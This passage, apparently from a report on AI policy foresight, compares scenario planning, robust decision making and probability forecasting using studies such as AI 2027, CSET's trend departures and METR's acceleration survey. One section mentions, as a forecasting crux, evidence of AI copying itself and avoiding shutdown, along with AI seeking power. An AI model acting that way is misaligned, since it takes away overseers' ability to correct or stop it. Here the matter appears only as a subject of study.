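Adding a plan that the ministry would reject can change which of the other plans has the smallest worst regret. Suppose a fourth plan costs $900 million, of which the national government refunds $800 million if 60,000 jobs disappear. Its worst regret is $900 million, so the ministry would not choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the rapid future to $100 million, which raises the flexible plan's worst regret to $692 million. Paying for every place now still has a worst regret of $600 million, so it becomes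 the preferred plan, although neither plan has changed. Ranking by regret is therefore useful for finding plans to examine but a poor way to make the final choice.

The method also needs a model that can calculate how each plan would turn out. Engineers have such models for reservoirs, but AI policy planners mostly have to estimate the costs by judgement, as in this example. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer the method for futures that are hard to predict, though planners still have to predict what each plan would do in each future.

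### Experiments on the effects of scenarios

The Good Judgment Project made the most direct comparison between scenario and probability training. In the first year of its tournament, researchers randomly assigned forecasters to one of two training modules, each about 45 minutes long, or to none. Scenario training taught forecasters to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

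Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that scenario training improved accuracy and probability training improved it more. The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
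|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Scenario training helped least in the middle two weeks of a question, when forecasters working alone scored 0.40 with or without it and teams scored 0.33 either way. In the last week it helped forecasters working alone a little, but teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of teams with no training. The project dropped scenario training in its second year.

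This is strong evidence that probability training is better for short-range forecasts (the questions stayed open for 102 days on average). It does not test scenario planning, because the forecasters had no plan to test and the researchers scored only their probabilities.

In 1993, the business strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker ran experiments in which MBA students gave ranges for quantities such as a company's market share. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that people find detailed stories more believable than they should, which offsets their overconfidence by making them accept possibilities they would otherwise rule out.

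By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts for the next five decades than a control group did. Among other differences between the studies, Schoemaker's had no control group, but his students knew more about the subject. Neither result shows that scenarios make people's confidence more accurate, because a wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow.

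*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three field experiments. At day-long workshops, experienced freight transport professionals judged investments such as highways and ports over a 30-year period. Each participant studied one randomly assigned scenario and later heard about the others.

- Experts often changed their minds, but their overall confidence did not change. In the second experiment, 69.5% of judgements changed after experts had seen several scenarios, while average confidence moved only from 0.811 to 0.814.
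- After studying one scenario, experts tended to move towards the investments that suited it. When a judgement changed about an investment that was useful in the scenario, it became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements.
- Experts who were certain beforehand were harder to move. In the second experiment they changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% among all the experts.
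- Seeing several scenarios made experts prefer flexibility. In the third experiment, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%.

The last result is encouraging for planners who want robust plans, but the experiments had no control group, so experts might also have become more flexible after a day of discussion without scenarios. The researchers tested a single workshop, while Shell uses scenarios continually. They also did not check how long the changes lasted.

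None of these studies measured whether plans made with scenarios worked out better. Phadnis and colleagues mention a survey that found faster growth and higher profits at firms that used scenario planning, but successful firms may be more likely to pay for it. None of the experiments concerned AI. A large company could test scenario planning by having half its divisions, chosen at random, use it. Several years later, it could compare how much each half had lost to events its plans had not covered.

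### Vivid stories that suit their authors

The transport experts moved towards whichever scenario they had studied, which is close to what critics of scenarios fear. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a report for the Brookings Institution, use the name "futurethink" for making predictions about AI and other technologies from fictional scenarios. They share the forecasters' worry that detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, and they also argue that:

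- Frightening stories make people ignore probability and concentrate on avoiding the feared outcome.
- Officials given several scenarios may still fix on one of them.
- When an agency commissions a scenario about a particular threat, the threat comes to seem more likely because the agency chose it.

In 1960, about 90% of RAND's nuclear scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Fiction has also influenced presidents. Bill Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot.

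AI scenarios can also persuade readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. Inference Magazine's review suggests that people can read it as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction meant to win them over to its authors' beliefs.

Different scenario sets may also share contributors and assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were also in the expert group for the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. So if both describe a rapid take-off, they are not independent warnings.

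Some of this criticism has good answers. Montgomery and Nelson accept that people who avoid written scenarios still have stories in mind, usually ones in which the future resembles the past. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. A scenario can also be useful even if it is unlikely. In a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, officials discovered that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients, which would matter in any large epidemic.

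Showing people several scenarios of similar length and detail is probably the best way to keep one vivid scenario from swaying them too much. The freight experiments support this a little, since experts moved towards a single scenario but became more open to flexible plans after seeing several. Montgomery and Nelson also recommend including both ordinary and exotic futures, and saying which ideas come from fiction.

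As another safeguard, they advise planners to build scenarios that change the present as little as possible and to avoid assuming major technical breakthroughs, but this is riskier for AI. Someone who had applied this advice strictly in 2020 would probably have rejected a scenario in which, by 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person a working week. Rejecting every surprising future also favours authors who expect little to change.

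### Generating scenarios with AI

A workshop usually produces three to five scenarios, and few organisations can repeat it whenever conditions change. Language models can draft scenarios much faster, but Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) warn in *Polyscene* that the models' stories read smoothly while often contradicting themselves or including invented facts. Fluent writing makes these faults harder to notice, so using language models could worsen the problem of vividness.

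In their own system, the analyst lists the actors, the possible events, and what each event requires and changes. The program then searches for every outcome that a limited number of events can produce and returns one scenario for each, without using a language model to write stories. In their simplified version of Shell's problem, for example, one rule is that an oil embargo can last only while the exporting countries cooperate, so the program rejects any story in which the exporters stop cooperating and the embargo continues.

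The system was tested on six countries, using data up to 1 January 2021 and allowing five events per story. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Across the eight scenarios the program found, five of the 15 pairs went to war. In reality, three pairs went to war over the next five years, all among those five.

Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. But the test is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers built the system after the wars had started, and hostile pairs are easy to identify. In a second test, on shipping routes, the system found the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

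A planner could use the same approach for AI. The rules might require a vote in Congress for a licensing law, or more chips before a company can train a larger model. The program would then find combinations that nobody in a workshop had thought of, and the planner could run it again after each major event. It would still miss any kind of event that the planner had not listed, and people would have to judge which of the many outcomes matter for the decision.

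### Checks for a poor scenario set

Before relying on a set of scenarios, a planner can look for these faults:

- The same plan is best in every scenario. Either the planner does not need scenarios for this decision, or the authors left out the futures in which the plan fails. Asking someone who opposes the plan to write one more scenario will usually show which.
- The scenarios are all versions of one story. If they differ only in how soon AGI arrives, the set cannot test a plan against slow adoption or a change in the law.
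- Something already settled varies between scenarios, or something still open stays the same in all of them.
- One scenario is much longer or more dramatic than the rest. Readers will probably remember it and plan for it.
- Two parts of a scenario could not both be true, such as strict worldwide limits on training alongside rapid growth in the largest training runs.
- Nobody recorded which futures the authors deleted, or why.
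- The authors all expected roughly the same future before they began.
- The set has passed its date. The Centre for Future Generations stopped adding events in April 2025, so anyone using its scenarios now should first check which of their early years have already turned out differently.

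## Putting probabilities on scenarios and tracking them

A planner with a sound set of scenarios still has to decide how much to spend on each. In the retraining example, the labour ministry could spend $120 million on 12,000 training places for the gradual future and buy no more. Under the flexible plan, it would also reserve another 48,000. Compared with buying only the 12,000, the flexible plan leaves the ministry $1,248 million better off if the rapid future arrives and $96 million worse off if it doesn't. The extra places are therefore worth reserving if the rapid future has more than about a 7% chance (96 / 1,344). Without probabilities on its scenarios, the ministry can't judge whether the chance is that high.

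### Objections to the numbers

Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios. According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, the first generation of planners at Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN insisted that nobody should ever combine the two. They convinced most of their successors, but Millett thinks the question is far from settled.

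Planners who put probabilities on scenarios may prepare for the likeliest one and forget the rest. Suppose the ministry gives the bottleneck future a 20% chance, the gradual future 70% and the rapid future 10%. If it plans only for the gradual future, it buys 12,000 places, and its average cost across the three futures is $312 million. The flexible plan costs $274 million on average, so a ministry that uses all three probabilities will choose it. The mistake is ignoring the 10% chance, rather than estimating it. But busy officials do make that mistake, and ranking the scenarios by probability makes it easier to make.

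People assign weights even to scenarios that come without probabilities. A reader who sees three scenarios with rapid progress and one with a plateau may assume that rapid progress has a 75% chance. The writers may have included three only because rapid progress can go wrong in more ways than a plateau can.

### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists have already argued over whether to put probabilities on scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It said they were neither predictions nor forecasts, and that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

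The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), writing that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. Two months later Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that no method of giving probabilities to events a century away had won wide enough acceptance.

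IPCC (2007) sets out Schneider's side more fully. If experts don't assign probabilities, decision makers will do it themselves, without the techniques that experts use to control common biases. Something similar happened within weeks of the exchange, when climate modellers who wanted a probability range for global warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. They got a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C between 1990 and 2100, while another team, using a different method, got 1.1 to 4.5°C.

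The fullest reply to Schneider was *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, by Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004). They describe climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts' probabilities may then be wrong and lead governments to spend on too narrow a range of responses. Officials will also tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their existing priorities.

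Lempert and colleagues still use probabilities, but at the end of the analysis. Once robust decision making has produced a plan, the analyst calculates how likely the futures in which it fails would have to be before a different plan was justified. The ministry's 7% is a threshold of this kind.

They accept that it is simpler to start with probabilities when a problem is scientifically well defined, or when there is little opportunity to hedge against several dangers at once. AI policy often fits the second description. A regulator that must approve or block a model before a fixed date can't prepare for both outcomes as easily as a ministry can reserve training places, so it needs a probability, even a rough one.

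Neither side won outright, because the dispute covered two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers can estimate how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide by comparing climate models with temperature records that go back to 1856. The IPCC called the published probability distributions for that response a significant advance on its old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The argument continues over emissions, which depend on technology and on what governments decide, partly in response to climate forecasts. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) returns to the question. That spring, Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, repeated that predictions can undermine trust when uncertainty is deep.

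AI questions also differ in how much data forecasters have. Forecasters have years of data on the task time horizon and can give a probability distribution for it within each scenario. Nobody has comparable data on how governments will respond to AI that can do most research, so any probability for their response is closer to an opinion.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

People often overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario because each step in it seems likely. Suppose a scenario about AI has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

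A story's low probability does not make its outcome unlikely, because other stories may lead to the same outcome. If five mutually exclusive stories each have an 8% chance and all end with AI doing most software engineering, that ending has at least a 40% chance. A planner should therefore put the probability on the group of futures that a scenario represents, such as "AI does most software engineering by 2031", and treat the story as one example.

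Multiplication can also favour either side of an argument, depending on which outcome someone breaks into steps. In the study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments more than the worried participants did. If catastrophe needs ten steps at 80% each, it has an 11% chance. But the worried participants began a summary of their position with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs ten things at 80% each, survival has an 11% chance. Asking people to write out the steps to both outcomes exposes the inconsistency, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

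### Futures missing from the set

Probabilities for a set of scenarios should add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap, and few published sets meet both conditions. For example, "AI research accelerates" and "governments license AI" can both come true, so their probabilities could add up to more than 100%.

A gap in the set is harder to notice. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, described three scenarios for 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They crossed two uncertainties, US–China tensions and the fortunes of the US AI industry:

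| Scenario | US–China tensions | US AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Rising | Growing fast |
| Virtually Integrated | Falling | Growing fast |
| Domestic & Securitized | Rising | Shrinking |
| None, because it seemed unlikely | Falling | Shrinking |

Suppose an analyst gives the missing future a 10% chance and the three published scenarios 45%, 35% and 10%. Rescaling those three to add up to 100% makes them 50%, 39% and 11%. The missing future then has a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. If tensions fell and the AI industry shrank, the analyst would have to treat this as evidence for scenarios that each match only one of those changes.

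A simple remedy is to add "something else" to the list of scenarios and give it a probability, say 10%. Suppose an event then occurs that had a 2% chance under every listed scenario but about a 20% chance under "something else". The probability of "something else" rises to 53% (0.02 / 0.038). The 20% is a guess, but the increase is a sign that the planner needs new scenarios.

### When "closest to" is not a probability

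Asking which scenario will best match what happens avoids gaps between scenarios, because one always fits better than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used this wording to ask about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself.

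The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match and 28% to choose the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. That confused an expected share of the panel with a probability, and the closest match with a scenario that happens in full. By 2030 AI might outcompete every software engineer without curing any cancers, and panelists might still call the rapid scenario the closest match. A scenario is therefore more likely to be the closest match than to happen in full.

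The other distinction is the one described earlier, between a share of votes and a probability. Two panelists could give almost the same answer with very different beliefs:

- One sees a 20% chance of obviously rapid progress, in which case 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. Otherwise 10% would choose it. The expected share is 24% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%).
- Another is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that exactly 24% will choose it.

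One of these panelists puts the chance that a majority of the panel will choose the rapid scenario at 20%, and the other puts it at zero. Asking for that chance directly would have given the institute a probability it could score in 2030.

### The date in the title of *AI 2027*

Readers can also mistake the date in a scenario for its authors' central estimate. In *AI 2027*, an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. One of its authors, Eli Lifland, had medians of 2027 and 2028 at publication and soon revised them to 2029 and 2030. The AI Futures Project has since explained, in a note added to the scenario, that 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

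The mode comes before the median whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. These invented figures show how:

| Year the milestone arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 45% | 100% |

Here the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. An author who wants to describe the most likely year is right to choose 2027, but there is a 70% chance that the milestone arrives later or never. The chance that events follow the story set in 2027 is far below 20%, because its details about companies, governments and accidents would also have to be right. Scenario authors could avoid most of this confusion by printing the whole distribution next to the story.

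### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

A probability on a scenario is soon out of date unless someone keeps checking it. In 2026, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus published a procedure for doing this, which they call Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It develops Scoblic and Tetlock's idea of short-run questions that show which scenario is emerging. It has five steps:

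1. The organisers agree with the people who will use the results on the topic, the aims and the period to cover.
2. Subject experts write scenarios by the usual methods and break each into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. They then turn the signals into questions with resolution criteria. They keep the questions with the highest value of information, which are those whose answers would teach decision makers most.
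3. The organisers arrange the questions on a map under the drivers they belong to and decide which matter most.
4. Forecasters answer the questions, and the organisers feed their probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios. If a result is surprising, the organisers check the assumptions behind the scenarios.
5. The organisers brief decision makers and start again, in time for the next round of planning.

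The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) defines a driver as something that directly influences the issue, a sub-driver as a narrower part of a driver, and a signal as a specific metric or event that shows how a driver is changing. The most useful signals are signposts, which point to one scenario over the others.

For the labour ministry, the drivers are the two it used for its grid, the pace of AI research and how quickly companies reorganise. It might ask:

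| Driver | Signpost | Scorable question |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | AI matches people on long research projects | Will METR report by 30 June 2028 that a model beat human researchers on month-long projects? |
| Reorganisation | Companies hire fewer beginners | Will people with at most one year of experience make up less than 5% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2027? |
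| Both | Developer jobs fall | Will official US statistics show at least 5% fewer software developers in 2027 than in 2026? |

The question about developer jobs is closest to what the ministry cares about but least useful as a warning, because in the scenario where AI is very capable and companies are slow to use it, jobs hold steady until they fall all at once. The questions about research and hiring could give the ministry time to open courses.

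### Working out one update

To turn an answer into a new probability for a scenario, planners have to estimate how likely the signpost is in each scenario. Suppose the ministry gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance. It thinks the signpost about month-long research has a 60% chance of appearing by the deadline in the rapid scenario and a 15% chance otherwise. Among 1,000 futures, that gives:

| | Signpost appears | Signpost does not appear | Total |
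|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Other futures | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the signpost appears, the chance of the rapid scenario rises to 120/240, or 50%. If the deadline passes without it, the chance falls to 80/760, or about 11%.

The ministry can update its probabilities before the deadline. If the signpost is equally likely to appear at any time in the period, then halfway through, it will not yet have appeared in 140 of the rapid futures and 740 of the others. If the ministry has not seen it by then, the chance of the rapid scenario has already fallen to 16%.

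The 15% has to be an average over all the other scenarios. Suppose the gradual and bottleneck futures each have a 40% chance, and the signpost has a 25% chance in the gradual one and 5% in the bottleneck one. One answer then updates all three:

| Scenario | Before | If the signpost appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 20% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradual | 40% | 42% | 39% |
| Bottleneck | 40% | 8% | 50% |

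How far a signpost shifts the probabilities depends mostly on how many times likelier it is in one scenario than in another. If the signpost had a 30% chance outside the rapid scenario instead of 15%, seeing it would raise the probability of the rapid scenario only to 33%. People tend to see an event as more telling once it has happened, so planners should write these chances down beforehand.

Planners can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second signpost has the same chances of 60% and 15%, and within each scenario the two appear independently. Seeing both would raise the probability of the rapid scenario to 80%. But if the second is another research test that the same model passes in the same week, it adds almost no new evidence, and the probability should stay near 50%.

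A signpost can change beliefs a great deal without changing the decision. The ministry's flexible plan is cheapest when the chance of the rapid future is between about 7% and 67%, so the ministry would choose it at 11%, 20% or 50%. Two independent signposts would raise the chance to 80%, which would justify paying for all 60,000 places immediately. Two independent signposts are therefore more useful to the ministry than one measured very precisely.

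If the signpost is a policy, such as a licensing law, forecasters can't infer its effects just from seeing it adopted, because of the confounding described under the third test. Estimating the chance of one event given another is also hard to automate, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

### Trend departures at CSET

Page and colleagues tracked their three scenarios for 2025 without estimating the chance of any signpost. For each metric, they projected past data forward and asked a crowd, mainly graduate students, for a forecast. They divided the difference between the two, which they called the trend departure, by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval so they could compare metrics.

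For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gave a departure of 0.9. The average departure across this and three other metrics, on visas, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace, was 0.6 towards greater tension.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They did not add up the departures for each scenario, on the grounds that this would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics. Doing the sum with their figures shows how much it would have mattered:

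| Predictor | Departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Defense Department investment in AI research | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | Not a predictor | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remote work in technology | 5.2 | Not a predictor | −5.2 | +5.2 |
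| Sum | | +1.0 | −4.3 | +4.3 |

The sum puts Virtually Integrated far ahead, because the number of remote software jobs soared during the pandemic. Page and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by giving that metric little weight. They were right, since by 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, as in Tense Economic-Security Balance. But they chose the direction by judgement, and a reader could not have worked it out from the numbers alone.

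The departures do measure surprise, so they are useful as a warning. Page and colleagues point out that two policymakers may disagree about whether a scenario is coming and still agree on what to do if it is. The policymakers can settle the response in advance and let the metrics trigger a review. Reviewers might find that something unrelated to the scenario, such as a pandemic, caused the departure.

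### Searching for questions that would change minds

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study looked for questions that could settle a disagreement about AI catastrophe. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. After eight weeks, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

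The participants searched for cruxes, which the institute defined as questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100 the most on average. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Learning whether an important finding has happened may do little to change an estimate if the finding is unlikely. Suppose a sceptic gives the finding a 1% chance and would raise an estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. For those numbers to be consistent, the sceptic's estimate without the finding has to be about 0.09%, since 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.09% is about 0.1%. So there is a 99% chance that the sceptic would learn in 2030 that the finding hadn't happened and lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

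The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress on many AI abilities and near-term economic effects are often debated, but they were weak cruxes for both sides. A planner who tracks only benchmark scores and job losses will therefore collect a lot of data that would do little to change either side's view of the risk of catastrophe.

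Part of the disagreement concerned dates far beyond 2030. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Someone who expects change over centuries can accept almost any result from the next few years. Signposts won't settle a disagreement like that in time, so planners should choose precautions that make sense whichever side is right.

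### METR's pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested signposts for a narrower dispute over whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a survey of eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting it, whom METR calls experts, and ten superforecasters.

The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, three times the old pace.

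| Forecast of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Converting the medians into odds shows how strongly each group treated the signpost as evidence. The superforecasters' medians imply that the signpost was about 2.5 times as likely in a future with the acceleration as in one without. For experts the ratio was almost exactly 1, so their median forecast barely changed. That is odd, because someone who thinks AI could automate research should raise their forecast after such a result. With eight people, though, a median may not move even when several individual forecasts do.

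A high score on RE-Bench, which uses research tasks that take about a day, was a poor signpost because many participants already expected one by 2027. An event that people expect in every scenario can't help them tell the scenarios apart.

The groups disagreed far more about consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Experts generally thought that such an acceleration implied AGI and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention.

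Month-long research projects are therefore a promising signpost for the speed of AI research but a poor one for its effects on society. A planner who cares about those effects needs separate signposts, such as how quickly companies can build power stations. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Whether tracking improves decisions

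There is little evidence that this combined method leads to better decisions. CSET ran the most direct trials, which measured forecasts and disagreements rather than decisions. Its early analysis of 16 metrics with known results suggested that the crowd might be able to predict when a metric would leave its trend, which is necessary for an alarm to work.

In a later trial, CSET asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. It divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve and those who did not, and compared their forecasts on specific metrics with more than 2,700 forecasts from a crowd of nearly 400. The two groups differed most clearly on public confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The crowd agreed on all three with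 the group that did not expect improvement.

A crowd can help settle disagreements about future revenue, but not about what that revenue would mean. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists did. CSET described the trial as a proof of concept and hoped that such exercises would make people adjust their expectations, but that would not show that people choose better policies.

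Getting officials to use forecasts has been difficult. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by a group that works on reforming US foreign policy, mentions a study of the intelligence community's tournament and a similar effort, which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* attributes this to internal politics, and adds that the tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over questions that mattered for policy. It recommends involving officials in writing the questions. In Integrated Strategic Forecasting, officials are consulted on the topic, aims and period in the first step, and subject experts write the questions in the second. Involving officials in writing the questions should make the forecasts more relevant, though officials can still ignore answers they don't like.

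Scenario planning has a similar gap. The National Academy of Public Administration (2016) notes that its benefits are indirect and hard to measure, even at Shell. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviews research on both forecasting and foresight and calls much of it immature. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, present forecasting as an addition to scenario planning rather than a replacement. This is sensible advice on how to introduce forecasting, but it isn't a measurement of results.

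Researchers could use a simulated crisis to test the combination of scenarios and probability forecasts without waiting years for an outcome. They could write a ten-year history for an invented country and give every team of planners the same scenarios, budget and yearly news. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also get signposts with probabilities to update. Because the researchers would know how the history ends, they could compare what each team's plan cost, how early the team changed course, and how often it did so for a false alarm.
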